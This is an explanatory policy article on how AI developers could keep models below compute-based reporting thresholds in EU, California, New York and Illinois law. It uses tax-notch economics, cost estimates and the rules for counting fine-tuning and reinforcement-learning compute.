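# Strategic avoidance of compute-based AI reporting thresholds

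## The compute thresholds in force and what crossing them triggers

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which a company that trains an artificial intelligence model takes on legal duties. The company may have to publish its safety practices, report accidents to a government office, or tell a regulator that the model exists. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have such laws, although those in New York and Illinois take effect only in January 2027. Strategic avoidance means keeping a model below a threshold so that the duties never apply. A developer can do this by using less computation or by leaving some of it out of the count. Most models fall below the thresholds because nobody had a reason to make them bigger, so a low count alone is not a sign of avoidance.

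### FLOP and training compute

The unit in these laws is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. It measures the amount of computation done and is easy to confuse with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip runs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this mistake when it spells out the unit as a speed.

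Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into producing a model. Each law has its own rule about what belongs in that total, and much of the room for avoidance lies in those rules. For the main training run, though, there is a standard estimate that anyone can work out on paper:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters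 for each token, N is the number in use. The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, so it is good for orders of magnitude but less reliable when a model is close to a threshold.

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American state threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the developer would reach the European threshold at about 4 trillion tokens and the American one at about 42 trillion.

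### Why legislators chose compute

The developer chooses N and D before the run begins, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before spending the money. Few other measures of a model can be estimated this early. A test of dangerous capabilities requires a model that is at least partly trained, and its result depends on how hard the testers try to elicit those capabilities.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The review must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria apply to future revisions, so they are only indirect evidence of why the legislature chose compute as the trigger. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is harder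 for outsiders to verify than is often assumed, because they can apply the formula only if the developer publishes the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D), or if someone can infer them.

Compute is also a rough guide to capability. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so the EU AI Act treats a large run as grounds for presuming "high impact capabilities". But better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, so Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, makes the European Commission responsible for amending the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. Governor Gavin Newsom of California criticised reliance on model size more sharply in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models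 could give the public "a false sense of security", because small specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The legislature partly accepted this point a year later, when it found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

The remaining reason for a high threshold is that it spares small developers. Another finding in SB 53 says the aim is to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In this respect, the thresholds have worked as planned. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, and the true numbers are probably higher because many developers publish too little to support an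 estimate, but the lower threshold still covers far more models than the higher one.

### From a federal order to the state laws

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the 10^26 threshold by requiring companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and his administration's own scheme for reviewing new frontier models, which dates from June 2026, is voluntary. Although the order is no longer in force, CSIS calls its threshold the reference point for most of the state bills and a benchmark for the European negotiators, who were drafting their own rules for large models at about the time the order was issued.

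The EU uses two lower thresholds. The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, and ensure cybersecurity. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. A developer planning a run above the threshold therefore cannot wait until training ends to notify the Commission.

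Crossing the European threshold of 10^25 creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may try to rebut. The European AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules, may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which triggers the full set of duties. Staying below the threshold therefore makes regulation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Whether the threshold should stay at 10^25 is disputed. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the industry expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The rules still became enforceable in August. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes described in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*,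 on AI in machinery and the meaning of a "safety component", concern the separate rules on high-risk systems.

In the United States, the states took over setting compute thresholds. California's SB 1047 would have combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a second test, a compute cost of at least $100 million, but it was vetoed. California then enacted SB 53, which uses revenue as the second test. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or begun to. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

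SB 53 imposes duties on frontier developers below the revenue line too, though CSIS reads it as covering only those above. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, with basic details such as the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employee whistleblowers. A large frontier developer, one above the revenue line, must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from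 using its models internally.

Under SB 53's penalty clause, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. A start-up that uses investors' money to train a model above 10^26 operations also has duties under the law, but it faces no civil penalty under that clause for neglecting them, although a whistleblower can still sue it.

New York's law initially differed from California's but is now nearly the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026. An earlier version had a second tier for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, if they cost at least $5 million in compute. The amended text drops distillation. According to Morrison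 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also replaces a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the new text, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

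Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which sets the same thresholds in almost the same words. The act adds an annual audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance and must publish the auditor's report with redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires a comparable audit. Disclosure statements and whistleblower protections begin on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The transparency report has no later start date of its own, yet it must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. This mismatch will hardly affect a company that already complies in California.

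Federal law could displace all of this. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would override the state laws and let the federal government stop a model's release, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026). The table is current as of December 2026.

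| Law | Compute trigger | Second trigger | Main duties | Dates and deadlines | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | None | Technical documentation; copyright policy | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101 as adopted in 2024) |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation below it | None | The duties above, plus notification, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Notification within two weeks; enforceable since August 2026 | As above |
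| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | All frontier developers: transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection. Large ones: also a framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use | In force since January 1, 2026; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation (large developers only) |
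| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | As in California, without the whistleblower rules; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | From January 1, 2027; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (large developers only); $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
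| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | As in California; large developers also file a disclosure statement, pay a share of costs and undergo an annual audit | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (large developers only); $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |

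### Duties on a model and duties on a developer

Some of these duties apply to a particular model, and others to the company that made it. A developer can avoid a model-level duty by keeping that one model below the threshold, but it must keep every model below the threshold to avoid a developer-level duty.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains model A with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then model B with 9 × 10^25. California requires a transparency report for A but not for B. It also requires the company to report a critical safety incident involving A within 15 days, but only encourages it to report one involving B. The company remains a frontier developer even though B is smaller, because California's definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and does not provide for the status to lapse. It must therefore keep publishing and following its framework and protecting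 its whistleblowers, whatever it trains next. Illinois's definition uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", which might let a company argue that it is no longer a frontier developer. No court has ruled on that argument.

The developer-level duties are weaker than they look, however, because most of their content still refers to frontier models. The framework has to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", so A is in it and B is not. The quarterly summaries concern the internal use of frontier models. The Illinois audit checks compliance with those same requirements, and so has no more reach over B than they do. Even the disclosure statement in New York and Illinois is a condition for developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and a company that had retired A and ran only B could argue that it no longer needed one. (The clause that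 sets the daily fine does not help, since in both states it speaks of a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines.)

California's whistleblower rules are the main exception. They are in the Labor Code and have their own definition of catastrophic risk, which covers foundation models of any size made by a frontier developer. An employee who works on critical safety risks and has good reason to think that B is dangerous has the same protection as one who warns about A. The Illinois definition covers only frontier models, so an employee who warns about B there would have to show a breach of the Act instead.

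Almost all the European duties apply to individual models. Each model is classified separately, so a provider with one systemic-risk model owes only the basic duties on its next one if that one stays below 10^25. On paper, this makes the European threshold the easiest to avoid one model at a time, which is why the AI Office's power to designate smaller models matters so much. The three American states have no such power. If a model just under 10^26 worried California's officials, the Department of Technology could recommend a new definition, but the legislature would have to pass it.

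The revenue test is the same for all of a company's models. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot get under $500 million by housing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary that it controls. But revenue matters only once a company starts training a frontier model. A company with $100 billion in sales and no model above 10^26 FLOP has no obligations under any of the three state laws, and it becomes a large frontier developer on the day it starts training its first such model.

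## When staying just below a threshold pays

Whether a developer gains by stopping just short of a compute threshold depends on the cost of the duties it would avoid and the value of the compute it would give up. Tax economists have a well-developed way of analyzing such choices because tax schedules contain many thresholds.

### Kinks, notches and bunching

A kink is a threshold that changes only the cost of each unit beyond it. Ordinary income tax brackets are kinks, because someone who earns a dollar over the boundary pays the higher rate on that dollar alone. A notch is a threshold at which the total cost jumps. Suppose a country taxes all of a person's income at 5% if it is $100,000 or less, and at 6% if it is more. Someone earning $100,000 keeps $95,000, but someone earning $100,500 keeps only $94,470 and would have to earn about $101,064 to keep $95,000.

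Pakistan's income tax had many notches like this, and Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used them to work out how a notch changes the distribution of incomes. Incomes would otherwise form a smooth distribution, but people who would have earned slightly more than the threshold cut back to it. This produces bunching, an unusual concentration of people just below the threshold. Its size is the excess mass, the number of people there beyond what the smooth distribution would contain. Those people are missing from the incomes just above the threshold, so that range empties out. How many people move depends on the marginal buncher, the person for whom earning the threshold amount is exactly as good as earning the best amount above it. Everyone who would have earned more than the threshold but less than the marginal buncher if there were no notch drops down to the threshold.

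Kinks also cause bunching, but they create a much weaker incentive and don't empty the range just above them. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found bunching at only two places in the American income tax.

In real data, the range just above a notch is never quite empty, because some people don't notice the threshold or can't easily adjust. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, the published version of the Pakistani study, uses the number of people in that range to measure how much these frictions reduce bunching. In the example above, nobody should choose to earn between $100,000 and $101,064, because earning less would bring both more money and more free time. This method doesn't carry over to AI, because a developer slightly above a compute threshold gets a slightly better model in return for the burden of reporting. A few models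 just above 10^26 FLOP therefore would not prove that developers ignore the threshold.

### Why a reporting duty is a notch

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a compute threshold a "simple decision rule". How far a developer exceeds the threshold makes no difference. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a model at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP as for one at 5 × 10^26, so the work required jumps by a roughly fixed amount at the threshold. Kleven and Waseem call a fixed jump like this a "pure notch".

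A law can also combine a jump in cost at the threshold with a cost that keeps rising above it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done this. The law firm ZwillGen points out that its penalties were a percentage of computing cost, so a developer's possible fine would have grown with every FLOP above the threshold. SB 53 instead sets a fixed maximum fine per violation, which makes it close to a pure notch. The European duties are a little less clear-cut, since a more capable model probably needs more testing.

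### The break-even point

Suppose a developer plans to use C* FLOP, which is more than the threshold T. Each FLOP costs p, and crossing the threshold brings a fixed compliance cost F. Suppose also that the value of compute is logarithmic, meaning that every doubling is worth the same amount to the developer. A developer that is free to buy as much compute as it likes will stop at the point where one more FLOP is worth exactly what it costs. That point is C*, and knowing it is enough to work out the net value of any other amount of compute C:

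net value of C = pC* × ln C − pC

If the developer drops from C* to T, it loses pC* × ln(C*/T) in value and saves p(C* − T) on its compute bill. Writing x for C*/T, the net sacrifice is

pT × (x ln x − x + 1)

so dropping to the threshold pays when

x ln x − x + 1 < F/(pT)

When F is small, the largest plan worth cutting to stay below the threshold is about x = 1 + √(2F/(pT)). The square root appears because the last FLOP in a plan is barely worth its price. Giving up a little compute therefore loses almost nothing, and near the threshold the loss grows with the square of the amount given up. Even a cheap duty will move a few plans, and making it ten times cheaper shrinks the range of affected plans only to about a third of its width.

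Suppose pT, the cost of enough compute to reach the threshold, is $100 million. SB 1047 used that sum as its cost test alongside 10^26 FLOP. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, gives a roughly similar figure, putting individual training programmes at the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars. With pT at $100 million, a compliance cost of $1 million would lead developers to scale back plans up to about 14% above the threshold, and a cost of $10 million would do the same for plans up to about 48% above it. If all developers behaved this way and faced no frictions, the $10 million cost would leave many models at 10^26 FLOP and none between there and 1.48 × 10^26.

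For plans further above the threshold, the loss from staying below it soon far exceeds the cost of reporting. The loss is about $1.9 million for a plan at 1.2 times the threshold, $39 million at twice the threshold and $1.4 billion at ten times.

The same duties give developers a stronger incentive to stay below a threshold when it is lower. At the same price per FLOP, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs only $10 million. A compliance cost of $1 million then affects plans up to 48% above the threshold, and a cost of $10 million affects plans up to 2.7 times the threshold. European rules also require more, so the compliance cost F is probably larger there.

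Cheaper hardware has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If F stays at $10 million while the price of compute falls at that rate, the affected range widens from 48% to about 59% after one year and 74% after two. If legislators leave the threshold at the same number of FLOP, the incentive to stay under it slowly grows, at least for developers whose plans are still near it.

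### What the missing compute costs in quality

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute thresholds are fairly hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. They base this on scaling laws, which are observed regularities linking training compute to a model's "loss", its error when predicting text. A scaling law usually has the form

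loss ∝ C^(−α)

where α is a small positive number. Early published fits for language models put α at about 0.05. With that value, halving the compute raises the loss by about 3.5%, and cutting it to a tenth raises the loss by about 12%.

These percentages are hard to interpret, since a model with 3.5% higher loss isn't necessarily 3.5% less useful. The gap is easier to understand as a delay. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months as methods improved (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At the central estimate, a developer that gives up half its compute ends up with a model about 8.4 months behind the one it could have trained.

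| Planned compute, as a multiple of the threshold | Value lost by dropping to the threshold | Compute bill saved | Net sacrifice | Rise in loss (α = 0.05) | Equivalent delay in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $10.5 million | $10 million | $0.5 million | 0.5% | 1.2 months |
| 1.2 | $21.9 million | $20 million | $1.9 million | 0.9% | 2.2 months |
| 1.5 | $61 million | $50 million | $11 million | 2.0% | 4.9 months |
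| 2 | $139 million | $100 million | $39 million | 3.5% | 8.4 months |
| 5 | $805 million | $400 million | $405 million | 8.4% | 19.5 months |
| 10 | $2.3 billion | $900 million | $1.4 billion | 12% | 28 months |

The dollar columns assume that pT is $100 million. They support Heim and Koessler's argument for plans well above a threshold. When Epoch AI compiled a summary of its findings, the largest training run it knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and no plausible reporting duty costs $405 million. Their argument is weaker close to the threshold, because a developer gives up at most a few months of progress and gets most of the money back.

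Compute also predicts the quality of an individual model less reliably than a scaling law suggests. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, perhaps because it lacked their algorithmic improvements. A developer with unusually good methods may therefore feel it can give up some compute.

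### Estimates of the compliance cost

Less is known about F than about any other number in this calculation. The nearest to an official figure is an estimate from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that proposed quarterly reporting under President Biden's executive order. BIS estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, which Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides out to 333 hours per company. Even if lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour, a rate he quotes from a Californian cost study, the bill would be about $33,500. A cost of that size would affect only plans within about 3% of the threshold.

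Industry groups thought the estimate far too low. In its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, called the quarterly schedule too heavy a burden and asked for reports once or twice a year. The US Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also objected to the 5,000 hours, according to Rinehart. The only dollar estimate he cites is $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, and a cost in that range would affect plans up to 11% to 13% above the threshold. But the estimate comes from the chief executive of a company that helps shops take cryptocurrency payments, who isn't an obvious authority on frontier AI. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and they estimated between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year. He doesn't claim much for that exercise, and it probably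 doesn't deserve much weight.

There is less evidence on compliance costs in Europe. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, a summary of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, notes that the code gives no cost figure and says only that the work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Germany's statistical office has estimated costs of roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that, but its estimate is for a high-risk AI system, which falls under a separate part of the Act.

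On this evidence, $1 million looks like a reasonable estimate for the American paperwork, and perhaps a high one. A figure of $10 million would have to include expenses other than reporting, such as extra testing, a permanent compliance team, outside auditors or the expected cost of lawsuits. F includes only the costs that crossing the threshold adds, so it excludes any testing for dangerous capabilities that the developer would have done anyway.

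### How long a developer stays near a threshold

If a developer's planned compute grows fourfold a year, it passes through the whole range from 1 to 1.48 times the threshold in about 3.4 months. Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, crossing the range takes 2.9 months, and crossing the narrower 14% range takes one month.

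Training runs are separate events, though, and a developer may start a large one only once a year or so. If each run is five times the size of the last, and nothing else ties its size to the threshold, the chance that one of them falls in the 48% range is about one in four. For the 14% range, it is about one in twelve. Most developers growing at this pace would skip the range in which avoidance is worthwhile.

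Developers could stay just below the threshold for longer for two reasons. First, growth in training compute may slow. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of that growth since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that frontier developers should reach around 2027. If growth slowed by a third on a logarithmic scale, it would fall from fivefold to roughly threefold a year, and crossing the range just below the threshold would take a little over four months. Second, most of the developers now approaching 10^26 FLOP are not at the frontier, and their compute may grow more slowly than the headline rate. There could be many of them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and 61 even in its conservative scenario.

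A growing developer that expects to cross the threshold next year anyway only postpones the duties by staying below it this year. If the $10 million is a one-off cost of setting up a compliance system, and the developer can earn 10% a year on its money, a year's delay is worth about $1 million, and the affected range shrinks from 48% to 14%. If the $10 million recurs every year, a year's delay saves all of it. A developer's compute each year surely also depends on the year before, and Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that this kind of dependence can bias standard estimates of bunching.

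### What weakens the incentive

Developer-level duties weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold most for companies that have already crossed it. If such a company keeps its next model under 10^26 FLOP, it avoids only the duties attached to that model, which are a small fraction of what it could have avoided the first time. The incentive to stay below California's threshold is therefore strongest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue and no frontier model yet. A start-up below the revenue line has fewer duties to avoid.

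A lower threshold abroad can also reduce the gain from staying below a domestic one. A developer that sells its models in Europe and trains one with 9 × 10^25 FLOP must already meet the full European duties. It can reuse much of that work for the American states, so the extra cost of crossing 10^26 is small. The AI Office can also designate models below 10^25, which reduces the gain from staying under the European threshold. If a developer puts the chance of designation at 30%, its expected saving from staying below is only 70% of F.

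Reputation works in the same direction but is much harder to quantify. Customers and governments may question the motives of a developer whose best model is at 98% of a legal compute threshold, particularly if its rivals readily report theirs.

Rivalry probably matters more than any of these, because it changes the value of compute. In the calculation above, the developer buys compute until the last dollar it spends brings in just a dollar. A developer in a race may instead use every chip it can get and still want more. If its last dollar of compute brings in $1.50, it loses about 50 cents on even the first dollar of compute it gives up. The affected range then shrinks from 48% to about 16% for a compliance cost of $10 million, and from 14% to about 2% for a cost of $1 million. The smaller numbers seem more realistic for companies at the frontier, which compete on having the best model.

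### What strengthens it

Losing secrecy can make F much larger than the cost of the paperwork. A developer that notifies the European Commission of a coming training run reveals its plans to officials months before release, and a published framework shows competitors something about how the company works. A company that values its secrets at $20 million has a strong reason to stay below a threshold even if the forms take only an afternoon. Confidential treatment and redactions reduce this cost if the company trusts them.

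Liability also adds to F, because a company that crosses the threshold can be fined for breaking rules that didn't apply to it before. The European fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, so a 1% chance of the maximum fine adds $3 million to the expected cost of crossing. California's maximum of $1 million per violation adds much less, unless there are many violations.

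Better algorithms reduce the sacrifice involved in avoidance mainly for companies that are content to trail the leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of two to six each year. A developer that needs a fixed level of capability, say a model good enough to handle customer service, can therefore get there with less compute each year, and more such developers will fit under the threshold without giving anything up. A developer that wants the best model it can build still makes the same sacrifice shown in the table, at least when value is logarithmic, because better algorithms then raise the value of a run at the threshold and of a run above it by the same amount.

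### Real and reporting responses

The calculation so far assumes that the developer makes a real response, training with less compute and ending up with a weaker model. It could instead make a reporting response, training as planned and changing only what it counts or declares. The developer then loses no model quality, so the cost of the response no longer rises with the square of the distance from the threshold. The size of a reporting response is limited by how much computation the law excludes from the count or leaves unclear.

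Suppose a statute omits 30% of the computation that goes into a typical model. A project at 1.4 times the threshold then counts as 0.98 times the threshold, and its developer does not have to report. The developer has given up nothing and may not have avoided the threshold deliberately. This omission alone exempts projects over almost as wide a range of sizes as a $10 million compliance cost would by leading developers to change their projects, so the rules for counting computation deserve as much attention as the level of the threshold.

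Tax researchers have found ways to separate real changes in income from misreporting. Kleven and Waseem compared the income that wage earners declared with the wages that third parties reported for them, which are harder to falsify, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. Saez found that the bunching at one American tax credit came entirely from the self-employed, and showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain it. In both cases the evidence depends on whether someone other than the taxpayer also keeps a record. For AI, the obvious candidates to keep such records are the cloud companies that rent out chips. Heim and Koessler suggest that these companies could verify a developer's compute without disclosing proprietary details. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to do this.

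### Avoidance, evasion and "avoision"

Avoidance is reducing a duty by lawful means, such as training a smaller model to stay below a threshold. A developer that trains above the threshold and reports a false total is engaged in evasion, because it breaks the law to reduce its duty.

Outright evasion seems unlikely among large developers. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (Transformer, 2024) argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of eventually being caught. This is persuasive mainly because exposure would damage the company. A $1 million fine alone would hardly deter a developer that stood to save $10 million. The argument doesn't apply to a developer that interprets an unclear counting rule in its own favour and is prepared to defend that interpretation in public.

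The term for such conduct is "avoision", which Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, borrow from earlier legal writing to describe behaviour on the line between avoidance and evasion. They define it as conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the firm.

The test of intent is the difficult one to apply to compute thresholds. SB 53 is meant to spare companies behind the frontier, so a developer that gives up compute and accepts a weaker model is arguably doing what the legislature intended, even if its only motive is to avoid the paperwork. A developer that builds an equally capable model but counts its compute so that the total is lower is defeating the law's purpose, and "avoision" describes this well. A developer that reaches the same capability with less compute because its algorithms are better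 falls between the two. Heim and Koessler see such gains as ordinary technical progress, not circumvention. That seems right about the developer's conduct, but the model poses the same risk to the public either way.

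## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the compute count

The formula 6 × N × D covers a model's main training run, or pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Post-training is the training that follows. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to common questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Developers first used reinforcement learning mainly to make chatbots helpful and polite. They now also use it to teach models to work through long problems in mathematics and programming, which takes far more compute.

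### How large post-training has become

Post-training used to take too little compute to matter for a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. By the end of 2025, that estimate was far too low for the leading models. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said that post-training for its V3.2 model, released that December, used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training.

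Statements from two companies can't establish an industry average, and better figures are hard to find. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission, that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use.

A law that counted only pre-training compute would exempt more projects as post-training grew. If post-training takes r times as much compute as pre-training, such a law exempts projects whose total compute is up to 1 + r times the threshold. This hardly matters if r is 1%, but at 10% the exempt range above the threshold is nearly as wide as the 14% range in which it would be worth scaling back a plan to avoid a $1 million compliance cost. If the two stages use equal compute, a project can reach twice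 the threshold without any duties.

If a law counted only pre-training, the compute total would also depend on what a developer called each stage. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. No technical point separates the two stages, so the law would need a legal definition of pre-training.

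Reinforcement learning raises a further problem because much of its compute goes into generating attempts rather than training on them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on every attempt, training accounts for 75% of the total. If it generates four attempts for each one it trains on, training accounts for only 43%. The compute figure for this stage can therefore more than double if a law counts generation as well as training.

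### What each law counts

President Biden's executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed fine-tuning only for models that were already large. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning would not have counted if the starting model was below 10^26 operations.

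SB 53 closed that gap by counting compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets this as a cumulative count in *California's SB 53*. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words, and the Illinois General Assembly adopted them too.

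Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The main run alone is 10% below the American threshold of 10^26, but the two stages together use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 10% above it. All three states count both stages, so the model is a frontier model. It is far above the European threshold of 10^25 either way, but the same problem arises there for a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

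The company's duties may also begin well before it reaches 10^26 FLOP. California and New York cover a developer that "intends to use" that much compute, so a company that plans both stages from the start is a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training. If it plans only 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and later decides to quadruple it, it crosses the threshold when it makes that decision.

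None of the three American statutes defines "material", though the phrase "other material modifications" suggests that the legislators regarded fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material. The statutes also do not specify whether the compute for reinforcement learning includes generating the attempts the model learns from. It probably does, since the model could not learn without them, but a company wanting a lower total could argue otherwise.

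Under the statutes, compute used after a model's release still counts toward the threshold. If the company in the example released its model after pre-training and did the reinforcement learning six months later, the updated version would still count as 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company would have to publish a transparency report when it deployed that version. Once a model is above the threshold, the company must publish a new report whenever it deploys a "substantially modified" version. The statutes don't define "substantially" numerically and leave large frontier developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications qualify.

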